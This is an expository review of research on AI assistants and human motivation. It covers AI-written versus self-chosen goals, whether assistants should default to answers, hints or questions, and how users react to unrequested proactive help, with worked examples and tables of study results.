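4. The feedback chatbot gave no examples. GPT-4o checked each answer and asked about anything missing, for instance "When exactly do you want to achieve it?"
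5. The last chatbot combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

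Guidance improved people's goals and plans, and adding feedback improved them much further. Suggestions added nothing to guidance, and AI planning suggestions also did little for the essays in Gero and colleagues' experiment. But people who used the chatbot with the most features had a significantly weaker intention to act than people who had only read the rules.

The evidence on commitment is less clear. The paper's main text reports no significant difference between the fullest and simplest chatbots (p = 0.127), but an appendix reports a significant one (p = 0.005). The appendix's estimate, a fall of 0.24 points, fits the averages in the table better. That is only about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.19 when the AI wrote the goals. The experiment also ended on the day people set their goals, so nobody knows whether those with weaker intentions did less.

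### Why people become less committed

Schimpf, Maier and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate chatbots reduced people's autonomy, which is necessary for lasting motivation according to self-determination theory. A person who arrives wanting to get fitter and leaves with a goal that specifies a date, a number and a location may feel that the chatbot has taken over. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure autonomy, and they also offer other explanations.

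One possible explanation for the lower commitment is that making a goal specific shows people how much time and effort it will take. "Run a marathon" sounds less attractive after someone has written "Tuesdays, 6 a.m., in the park". In that case the chatbot may have helped its users realise that they never wanted the goal enough. But people who had just discovered how much their goals involved should have rated them as harder or less attainable, and they did neither. Commitment was also as low with the suggestion chatbot as with the feedback chatbot, even though the suggestion chatbot made goals no more specific than guidance alone did. A more realistic view of the goal therefore probably explains at most a small part of the lower commitment.

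Lack of effort seems to explain Chi and colleagues' results better, since retyping a goal takes very little thought. It doesn't explain the chatbot experiment well, because the people who had to answer the most follow-up questions were among the least keen to act. An earlier experiment with 259 people provides more direct evidence against it. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) had some participants enter at least five of their own goals, split each into milestones, and estimate its value and the hours it would take. An algorithm then told them which goal to put first. Other participants listed their goals for the week and picked the most important. The first group did roughly twice as much work, and all the goals were their own, yet their median motivation to pursue the recommended goal was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8 for people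 who had picked for themselves.

Losing the choice of goal seems to lower people's motivation in itself, though the algorithm's poor picks may also have contributed. The algorithm favoured small goals that people could finish quickly, and people found these less useful and less interesting than the goals they chose themselves. Lieder and colleagues also gave a third group a goal drawn at random from each person's own list. These people rated their goals as more useful and interesting than the algorithm's picks, but they were no more motivated to pursue them (6 out of 10), so a poor match can't be the whole explanation.

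Whether a goal suited the person may have mattered more in Chi and colleagues' experiment than they allow. To measure importance, they asked whether the goal "reflects what I truly want", and people rated the AI's goals 1.38 points lower. Chi and colleagues attribute this to lost ownership, but a poor fit could also have reduced ownership. The model had seen only a short text about the previous year, and nobody had asked what the person wanted from the next one. Someone who described a miserable year at work might receive a goal about taking proper lunch breaks when they had already decided to resign.

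The researchers' statistical analysis attributes 32% of the effect of who wrote the goals on later action to people's sense of ownership. That link may not be causal, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals but did not separately vary how much people felt they owned them. For example, a goal that fits badly could reduce both ownership and action.

A fairer test would give the same goal to people who chose it and people who didn't. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* reports a similar test with 30 groups of three people. Each group shared one goal, which one person had set, another had been assigned and the third had inherited. After a first attempt fell short, average willingness to continue was 84.65 for people who had set the goal, 75.58 for those assigned it and 65.92 for those who inherited it. Better wording can't explain the difference, because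 everyone in a group had the same goal, but the goal may have suited the person who set it better than the other two.

However, people will not necessarily neglect a goal because it comes from someone else. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for a professional body in Australia, reports little evidence that people exercise more when they set goals jointly with a practitioner than when the practitioner sets the goals alone. But people may defer more readily to a professional who has examined them than to a chatbot, and the comparison leaves out goals that people set entirely for themselves.

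On balance, the loss of choice explains these results best. Poor fit probably also contributes when an AI writes goals from little information, and a lack of effort explains the least. If that is right, an assistant should be able to sharpen a goal without reducing commitment, as long as the user makes the choice.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) tested an AI career coach called Leon. In a conversation of about 22 minutes, Leon asked people about their background, their priorities and what energised them, then helped them word three goals. Two weeks later, they reported more progress than people who had only typed in their goals (3.45 against 3.02 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.33). Their goals were also much more specific, and their commitment was no lower.

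Unlike the 2024 chatbots, Leon helped people decide what they wanted before it pressed for details, and it let them change the subject. About 40% of the goals its users set had nothing to do with their careers. Leon's approach may be why commitment held up, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. A written questionnaire on the same topics did almost as well as Leon (3.34, not a significant difference). The clearest added effect of the conversation was that people felt answerable to someone for the result.

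### One vague goal, two assistants

Marek, who has a full-time job and a young daughter, tells an assistant that he wants to "get back into music".

The first assistant writes Marek's goal for him: "By 31 March, I will practise the guitar for 30 minutes on four evenings a week, learn three complete songs and record each one, noting every session in a diary so that I can track my progress." The goal has a deadline and several numbers, so it would score well on the SMART checklist. Marek replies that it looks great, but the assistant has decided that getting back into music means practising alone, that he has four free evenings a week and that he would like to keep a diary.

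The second assistant asks Marek what he misses about music. After some thought, he says he misses playing with other people, especially Dave and Ana, whose band he left when his daughter was born. The question lets him choose the goal before anyone makes it more specific, and directs him towards something he would enjoy.

The assistant then asks Marek what would have to happen for him to feel that he was back. "One evening in Dave's garage," he says, "some time before the summer." The assistant points out that "before the summer" could mean almost any date and asks which one he means. He settles on the end of June. So far, the assistant has used the kind of feedback that improved goals most in the chatbot experiment, and Marek has supplied every detail.

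Next the assistant asks what is most likely to get in the way. Marek admits he is embarrassed about how rusty he is and will probably keep putting off the message to Dave. The assistant asks him to finish the sentence "If I notice myself putting it off, I will", and he adds "text Dave anyway and tell him I'm terrible".

This borrows from an exercise in which people picture the outcome they want, then the main obstacle, and then make an if-then plan for dealing with it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 21 studies of the exercise and found a modest benefit (g = 0.336, on much the same scale as d). The benefit was larger when a person led the exercise (0.465) than when participants worked from a document (0.277), and a chatbot might fall in between. Marek is also well placed to write the plan himself. People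 interviewed for *Implementation intentions as an acceptable health behaviour change strategy* generally found making their own plans easy and pleasant, partly because they knew their own circumstances.

Finally, the assistant asks Marek to write the goal in his own words. He types, "Play with Dave and Ana once before the end of June, even if it sounds awful." The assistant leaves his wording unchanged. If he had been stuck, it could have shown him a few goals other people had set and asked what he would change. It also offers to check in with him in mid-May, which he can decline, because feeling accountable seemed to help Leon's users.

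No experiment has directly compared these two conversations, and the second takes ten minutes while the first takes ten seconds. When Marek has no choice about a goal, such as finishing a compulsory safety course by Friday, he may well prefer the assistant that just writes him a timetable.

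## Setting the default: an answer, a hint or a question

An assistant's default is what it does when the user hasn't said what kind of help they want. Marek didn't say, so one assistant wrote him a goal and the other asked him a question. Every assistant has a default, whether or not its designer thought about it.

Leila, who does the accounts for a café, pastes a spreadsheet formula into an assistant and writes, "My total for March is too low." The formula stops at row 40, but the March sales continue to row 43. The assistant has at least four reasonable replies.

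- It could give the full answer: "Change B40 to B43."
- It could start with a hint: "Compare the last row in the formula with the last row of sales."
- It could start with a question: "Which rows should the total include?"
- It could ask which kind of help she wants: "Shall I fix it, or show you where to look?"

Whether the assistant starts with an answer, a hint or a question, Leila can ask for something else. But people tend to take the first help they're offered, so the default will often determine how much of the work she does herself.

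### Why defaults stick

Researchers have mostly studied defaults in decisions with a pre-selected option, such as whether to stay in a pension plan that some employers enrol staff in automatically. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of data covering 73,675 people. People chose an option much more often when it was pre-selected (d = 0.68), and for yes-or-no decisions the average gain was about 27 percentage points. But the effect varied widely. Ten of the 58 comparisons showed no clear effect, and in two of them people chose the pre-selected option less often.

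Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Leila might well see the assistant's first reply as both. She may assume the assistant knows what sort of help suits her, and may never think to ask for a hint. But she can override the default by typing a few words, and she meets it several times a week, whereas most people fill in a pension form once. Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in 2017, before assistants of this kind existed, so we can't use the 27 points to predict how many users would settle for a hint.

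Asking Leila what she wants avoids deciding for her. Having the choice may also support her motivation, as self-determination theory predicts. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) pooled 41 studies of children and adults and found that giving people choices raised their intrinsic motivation, effort, performance and sense of competence.

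Two details of that analysis make it less encouraging for designers. The effect was stronger for choices unrelated to what people were learning, such as the colour of a pen, than for choices between versions of a task, and choosing between a hint and an answer looks more like the second kind. The effect was also stronger when people made two to four choices in a row, and it weakened after five or more, according to a passage that York University quotes from the paper. An assistant that asked Leila about every formula would soon give her more than five choices.

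### When the answers stop

Most assistants today give a complete answer straight away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people get used to this and then lose it. A total of 1,222 people in the US, recruited online, took part in its three experiments.

In Experiment 1, people worked through 12 fraction problems that grew steadily harder. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. The others worked alone. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three problems unaided. Wrong answers carried no penalty, pay did not depend on the score, and a button let people skip any problem. Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence, meaning how long people keep trying at something they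 are free to abandon.

The table gives the average share of the final, unaided problems that people skipped or solved.

| Experiment | People analysed | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fractions) | 305 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 2 (fractions) | 585 | 0.10 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 3 (reading) | 168 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

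The gaps between the groups in Experiment 1 are probably too large. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed the weakest people from the group working alone, but equally weak people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. Together with exclusions for failing an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) but only 6 of the 191 with it (3%). The AI group may therefore have contained more people who would have struggled and skipped problems anyway.

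In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluded only people who solved none of them. The two groups then lost almost the same proportion of participants, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The group without AI also got a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost GPT-5. With these changes, the effect on solving shrank from d = −0.45 to −0.20, and the difference in skipping could now easily be due to chance (P = 0.239).

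Experiment 3 used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college entrance test. People answered five with or without AI and then three unaided. The difference in skipping was significant again, and it remained so after Liu and colleagues removed the two AI users with the lowest scores. But the totals were small, roughly 20 skipped questions against two or three, so a fairly small number of people could have produced the difference.

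The three experiments are good evidence that people solve fewer problems unaided just after an assistant has been giving them answers. The evidence on persistence is weaker. Liu and colleagues describe skipping as independent of ability because there was no penalty for a wrong guess, but someone who has just copied eleven answers has had less practice, so they find the next problem harder and have more reason to skip it. Losing a capable assistant is probably also more irritating than losing a page of old examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary effort starts to feel slow after a run of instant answers. That may be right, but they tested people within minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

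### People who asked for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Skipped afterwards | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Did not use it | 12% | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Never had AI (comparison group) | – | 0.07 | 0.77 |

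Users chose their own way of asking, so this difference doesn't prove that an assistant which gave hints would more than halve the skipping. Someone who mainly wanted to finish and collect the $3.40 would ask for answers while the AI was there and press "skip" once it had gone. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal. They did find that all the groups performed about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which makes large differences in skill unlikely, but problems like multiplying 2/3 by 1/2 reveal little about patience.

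The bottom two rows suggest that the groups differed from the start. People who ignored the AI and people who never had it both worked without help, yet those who ignored it solved 0.89 of the final problems and those who never had it solved 0.77. The most likely explanation is that the people who ignored the AI were confident with fractions or unusually keen to do them. People who asked for hints could differ from people who asked for answers in the same way.

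### Trials that vary the help itself

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in mathematics. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints, and some with a textbook and notes but no AI. Marks during practice rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the hints. When the AI was taken away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints prevented most of that loss, but students who received them did no better than those who had practised without AI.

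*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists six experiments, including this one, in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same AI tool more actively. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The methods ranged from withholding answers to making students take notes. In one of the other two experiments, students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ChatGPT. In the other, students who received written advice pasted questions into the chatbot less often, but their exam scores didn't improve.

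The same paper reports a new experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic, such as blockchain, with or without ordinary ChatGPT. Those with access learned more and enjoyed it more. A research assistant read the chat logs and judged that 61% of the students who used ChatGPT only worked with it, for example by having it explain concepts, while 9% only had it do the work for them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% mainly wanted answers. The difference may partly reflect how the two studies classified use, but the undergraduates were also there to learn, while Liu and colleagues' participants were earning a flat fee for doing fractions. People who want to learn may not need a default that pushes them to do the work themselves.

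Test scores are weak evidence of motivation. The best evidence on how hints and questions feel comes from *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), a study that taught 400 adults to turn word problems about fences into equations. All of them had already failed a simple problem of this kind. They attempted three practice problems and after each one got one of four kinds of feedback: the correct equation alone, the equation with a standard explanation, that explanation plus a few sentences about their own mistake, or a conversation with a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions.

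One person, for example, wrote x + 2y = 500 for a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, and the person corrected the expression to 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how a gate would change the amount of fencing. After another mistake and another question, the person arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Conversations like this led people to the correct equation after 64% of their errors. If six replies weren't enough to get there, the tutor gave the answer.

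The practice took 13.3 minutes with the tutor and about 7 minutes with either kind of explanation. People with the tutor found the session less frustrating than those who read explanations (by 0.39 standard deviations) and more interesting (by 0.38), although Asher and colleagues had predicted that they would resent the extra effort. They also rated it as less demanding in effort and emotion, and this difference was largest for those who had done worst on the problem at the start. People with the tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on harder versions of the practice problems, though this was only just significant (P = 0.048), and no higher on questions that went beyond what they had practised.

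This is encouraging for question-first designs, with some reservations. People had signed up for a lesson and had already attempted each problem, so their situation was very different from Leila's when she wrote about her March total. In the conversation about the gate, the tutor also praised the person warmly at nearly every step, and praise alone can raise interest, as it did in many of the reward experiments. Asher and colleagues measured interest only with a questionnaire, so they can't tell whether the tutor made anyone more persistent.

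Many people don't use a Socratic tutor when it's optional. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Students engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and it raised their test scores by just 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. People may also prefer answers even when they see the value of questions. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors who wanted to improve their teaching tried a Socratic chatbot and one that gave long written answers. They typically sent 10 messages to the Socratic chatbot and 4 to the other. Some preferred the long answers but thought they had learned more from the questions.

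### Questions or sentences for personal writing

An assistant can also ask questions instead of suggesting text. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write about gratitude for at least 15 minutes. Half wrote a letter to a particular person, and the others reflected on the good things in their lives. In each group, people got one of two kinds of help from GPT-4o.

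Bui and colleagues' scaffolding assistant showed questions in a side panel when the writer asked for one or had stopped typing for 20 seconds. For example, it might ask how a friendship had changed the writer's experience of a hobby. Their co-writing assistant suggested the next words or sentence at the cursor after about a second's pause, and the writer could press Tab to accept. When someone had typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." Writers using the co-writing assistant could also ask for advice in the side panel.

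| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Ownership, on a slider between "me" and "AI" | Higher with questions |
| Ownership, on a separate scale | No significant difference |
| Confidence in one's writing (self-efficacy) | No significant difference |
| How well the text said what the writer meant | No significant difference |
| How much writers disclosed about themselves, as rated by a language model | No significant difference |
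| Positive feelings | Rose more with suggested text |
| Usability | Higher with suggested text |

The two ownership results may both be right. On the slider, people divided the text between themselves and the AI, so anyone who had accepted a few phrases could truthfully move it a little towards the AI. On the scale, they rated how far the text felt like their own, and a letter to one's father can feel entirely one's own even if its opening came from the AI. The difference on the slider was also small, with the kind of help accounting for about 2% of the variation.

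Writers also accepted few of the suggestions, an average of 12% in letters and 18% in reflections, so the AI contributed less text than it would have by writing a draft. Those who accepted more reported less ownership (a correlation of −0.43) and a somewhat better experience with the tool. Like Liu and colleagues' hint users, writers chose how much help to accept, and those who cared less about the letter may have accepted more for that reason.

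In their comments, 12% of the people who got questions said that the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got suggested text. One writer complained that pausing to read a question triggered another, until "it would snowball". Others never noticed the panel or found that it was offline. The two kinds of help also differed in timing and position on the screen, so the experiment can't show that the questions themselves made the difference. It also can't show how either kind of help compares with writing alone, because everyone had AI.

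### Study modes

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. In this mode, OpenAI instructs the model to guide students with questions and checks of their understanding rather than hand over answers. Students have to switch it on, so ChatGPT's default is unchanged. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* describes a plan to eventually train this behaviour into its main models, which could change the default for everyone else.

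OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a test of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used Google Search and YouTube with AI features turned off. Neuroscience scores showed no distinguishable difference, though technical problems cut into study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the microeconomics gain could come from having any AI help rather than from study mode itself. OpenAI acknowledges that exam scores can miss changes in persistence and motivation. It is developing measures of both and studying them with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia.

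A question-first default can go wrong. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) asked for help understanding the word "synecdoche" and received a string of questions, then a quiz before he could reply. Furze also pointed out that a frustrated or bored student can switch the mode off.

### Choosing between the four

No experiment has compared all four defaults directly, so the ratings below combine the evidence above with some judgement.

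| Default | Time cost | Risk of annoyance | Ease of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Lowest | Low for people who want the result, higher for people who wanted to work it out | Poor, because nobody can unread an answer |
| Hint first | One more message if the hint isn't enough | Moderate, mainly for people in a hurry | Easy if "just tell me" works the first time |
| Question first | Highest, nearly double in Asher and colleagues' experiment | High for quick requests, low in a lesson after a real attempt | Easy if the assistant gives the answer on request |
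| Ask the user which | A few seconds each time | Low at first, but it grows with repetition | Easy, because the user picks the help before getting it |

The best argument for giving hints by default is that they are easy to override. If Leila gets a hint but wants the answer, she can ask for it and lose ten seconds, whereas once she has seen the answer, she can no longer find the mistake herself, even if she would have liked to. Under an answer-first default, she could keep that chance only by asking for a hint before she knew how hard the problem was. Defaulting to hints also addresses much of the objection that withholding answers is paternalistic, provided the assistant gives the answer as soon as she asks.

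Even so, the full answer is probably the better default for ordinary work. The losses that Liu and colleagues measured appeared when people had to continue alone, and Leila will still have her assistant tomorrow. She wants a correct total, and a sentence explaining the mistake would let her learn from it if she wants to. If every routine request led to a hint first, many users would probably switch to an assistant that just answered.

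A hint may be a better default when the user is practising. If Leila were taking a bookkeeping course and had already tried to fix the formula, the assistant could start with a hint, then ask a question if she was still stuck, and give the answer after a few exchanges or whenever she asked for it. It should ask one question at a time. If she hadn't tried yet, it could suggest that she try first, since Asher and colleagues' tutor helped only after an attempt.

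When the assistant can't tell whether the user is working or practising, it could ask once, at the start of a project, and remember the reply. This keeps the number of choices low and lets the user delegate on purpose. The user might well choose answers every time, as most of Liu and colleagues' participants did.

A designer who changes the default should also check that the assistant's replies change, because a model may keep giving answers after being told to give hints. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) measured how much a general-purpose model supported students' own reasoning in one introductory AI course, and treats this as a separate question from whether students learn more. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to get hints or answers and counted skips to test whether a hint-first default makes them more persistent. Such a trial would need many participants,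 because even in Experiment 2, with 585 people, the difference in skipping between those who had AI and those who didn't was too small to distinguish from chance.

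## Deciding when to offer help unasked

Suppose Leila's March total is too low because the formula misses the last three rows, and she hasn't noticed. Her assistant has access to the spreadsheet and could detect the error. She hasn't asked it anything, and it could do one of three things.

- It could wait until she asks.
- It could offer help: "The total leaves out the last three sales. Shall I extend the formula?"
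- It could act, by changing B40 to B43 and telling her afterwards.

Researchers call help "reactive" when the user requests it, and "proactive" or "anticipatory" when the assistant offers it or acts unasked. Some assistants switch between these during use. One is SpotMe, which helps people explore data dashboards. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) includes a questionnaire in which SpotMe's users rate whether it chose well between "staying silent, asking first, or helping directly". Inline completions are also unsolicited help, though their length matters as well as their timing. A coding agent that works for hours on a job its user assigned isn't acting unasked in this sense.

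If the assistant waits, Leila may send the café's owner a wrong figure, but if it speaks up, it interrupts her to point out a mistake she might have found herself a minute later.

### Why unrequested help can sting

Research on help between people describes self-threat, the feeling that an offer of help calls one's ability into question. According to self-affirmation theory, which Claude Steele proposed in 1988, people want to see themselves as capable and become defensive when something suggests otherwise. They may turn down help they could use, or think less of whoever offered it. An unrequested offer implies that someone else thinks the recipient needs help, whereas a person who asks has already decided that for themselves. Such an offer could therefore frustrate the needs for competence and autonomy at once.

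Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested reactions to requested and unrequested help using vignettes, short written scenes that people imagine themselves in. In Study 1, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they asked ChatGPT for ideas, while others read that a ChatGPT message popped up, beginning "Hey, let me help you with this." For the rest, the helper was a colleague called Taylor. Everyone then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

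In Study 2, 571 workers read a similar scene about PPointAI, an invented add-on for PowerPoint. In the scene, either they asked it for help, it offered help and asked "Would you like me to proceed?", or it said it had already made a draft and attached it.

| What people imagined | Self-threat | Willingness to accept the help |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: asking Taylor | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Study 1: unrequested message from Taylor | 2.83 | 5.46 |
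| Study 1: asking ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Study 1: unrequested message from ChatGPT | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Study 2: asking PPointAI | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Study 2: PPointAI offers and asks permission | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Study 2: PPointAI makes a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Across both helpers in Study 1, self-threat averaged 2.76 for unrequested help and 2.10 for requested help. This gap of 0.66 overstates the effect for AI, because unrequested help raised self-threat by 1.00 when it came from Taylor, the colleague, and by 0.33 when it came from ChatGPT. People already felt more threatened when they asked ChatGPT for help than when they asked Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest that people are comfortable asking a colleague because they expect to return the favour, and that this doesn't carry over to a chatbot. All the self-threat averages were below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant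 felt slightly threatened at most.

Asking permission did not reliably help. Harari and Amir had thought it might reduce the threat, but the scores for offering help and acting without asking were too close to tell apart (P = 0.518). Even a polite offer implies that the person needs help. This doesn't make permission pointless, because PPointAI attached its draft as a separate file and left the person's own slides alone even when it acted without asking. An assistant that rewrote those slides might well have scored worse.

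### Better helpers and prouder users

Several related experiments by Christopher Diebel, Marc Goutier, Martin Adam and Alexander Benlian suggest that how much unrequested help bothers people depends on the helper, the task and the user.

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports an experiment with 199 software developers in which unrequested help caused self-threat only when the agent was more competent than the developer. This is a problem for designers because the most capable assistants also have the most useful help to offer. If the result holds, offers could become more threatening as models improve. But people may also get used to being outperformed, as most bookkeepers have with calculators.

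The task matters because people take pride in only some of their work. Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, gave 135 people vignettes and found that unrequested help threatened people's self-image more when the task was part of how they saw themselves. For example, someone who cares about being good with figures might welcome an offer to tidy the layout of their invoices but resent an offer to help with their sums. An assistant can't tell this from a spreadsheet, but it could ask once which parts of a job the user wants to do themselves.

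In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) had 92 people imagine writing code with an AI called CoCreator, which took over the task either at their request or after offering. Loss of confidence in their own competence averaged 4.21 on a 7-point scale when CoCreator offered and 3.45 when they asked. The difference was significant after adjusting for age, programming frequency and other traits. Satisfaction with the system was 3.14 after an offer and 4.23 after a request.

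These numbers are larger than Harari and Amir's, and the wording probably explains part of the difference. CoCreator's offer began, "I have noticed that you are taking more time than usual". People who asked for help made the same remark about themselves, which is much easier to accept. The experiment therefore tested an offer combined with a criticism. In both versions, CoCreator would also write all the code and share it with the team without letting the person review it, which hardly anyone would want from a real tool. The results are weak evidence of how people would react to a modest offer to fix one function.

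*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* also reports that people who knew more about AI lost more confidence when they hadn't asked for the help. So designers shouldn't assume that experienced users won't mind offers that upset beginners.

### What programmers did with real offers

Nobody in these experiments received any actual help. Two studies of programmers recorded what people did with offers that arrived while they worked.

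In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant called Codellaborator and had 18 computer science students use three versions of it, all running on GPT-4. One version only answered requests. Another also sent messages and edited the code unasked, after events such as the student running the program or pausing for 30 seconds. The full version did all this, and also showed a moving cursor where the AI was working and kept conversations next to the code they were about.

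Students rated how disruptive each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. The version that only answered requests averaged 1.56, the proactive one 4.61, and the proactive one with a visible cursor 3.78. Both proactive versions were clearly more disruptive than the one that only answered requests. The visible cursor may have made proactive help less disruptive, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.131).

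Pu and colleagues also logged what happened to 398 unrequested interventions. Students engaged with 212 of them (53.3%), for instance by replying or using the AI's code. They ignored or didn't notice 138 (34.7%). The remaining 48 (12.1%) were disruptions, in which a student stopped to deal with the AI's action, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it.

Students' engagement depended heavily on timing. They engaged with 73% of the interventions that followed a pasted block of code and 67% of those that followed a run of the program. They ignored about half of the messages the AI sent after each completed block, many of which only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else. Interventions during idle time worked badly because students were usually thinking and preferred to try a problem themselves before asking for help. Students were disrupted 18 times while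 writing new code and only 4 times while debugging, although they interacted with the AI only about one and a half times as often while writing.

But engagement doesn't prove that an offer helped the user. Half of the students began to act more as reviewers of the AI's code than as programmers, and one said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". Another didn't see much difference between typing code and asking an AI to type it. In the tally of 398, an accepted offer counts as a success even if it made the program stop feeling like the student's own.

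In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea outside the laboratory. They added unrequested suggestions about code quality to Fleet, a programming editor made by JetBrains, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their own projects. When a small notice appeared, the developer could open the suggestion, close the notice or ignore it.

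| When the notice appeared | Number | Opened | Closed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit (saving a finished set of changes to the project's history) | 155 | 52% | not given | not given |
| After a vague request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| After the developer had declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% | about 8% |

A developer who has just committed code has finished a piece of work and has attention to spare. One said they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". A developer who has just refused an edit is usually in the middle of the work and knows what they want, and one participant said the follow-up felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues connect this with older research showing that mental workload drops between tasks.

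Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the notices also differed in what they offered, and the same people may not have received all three kinds equally often. Opening a suggestion is also weak evidence of approval, and only 27% of participants rated the AI's suggestions as reliable. Engagement rates stayed steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the suggestions were more than a novelty, but the number of computers still in use fell from 18 to 8. If people who disliked the notices left early, their departure would have kept the averages up.

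### Initiative without a loss of control

An assistant can sometimes start a conversation without making people feel less in charge. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) studied people scrolling through a social media feed that had become repetitive. For 14 of them, an AI described the feed ("about 75% food and fashion") and offered a few directions to click on. For another 14, a chat panel showed a general offer of help and waited for the user to begin. Perceived control averaged 5.14 out of 7 when the AI began and 4.89 when the user did, not a significant difference (P = 0.51). People also felt more strongly that they were actively exploring when the AI began.

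With 14 people in each group, though, this result is compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point of control to a gain of a full point. The AI also took fairly little initiative. A floating button appeared after about 20 posts, and the AI said nothing until the person tapped it. The clickable options may have helped as much as having the AI start the conversation, because half of the people with the waiting chat panel didn't open it in the first five minutes, and several of them didn't know what to type. People also don't make their feed or take pride in it, so an AI that comments on it has little sense of authorship to threaten.

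People can also keep control by deciding in advance when the assistant may step in. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, by Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with no AI, with a help button, or with a timer. Before each puzzle, people with the timer chose how long they had to be inactive before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. They performed about as well as people with the button and rated the AI as somewhat more helpful (5.05 against 4.08 out of 7), though that difference was significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The timer also gave people slightly longer to think, with help coming after an average pause of 7.3 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who pressed the button. But they were working under time pressure, losing a cent every second, and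 a novelist without that pressure might not want a timer at all.

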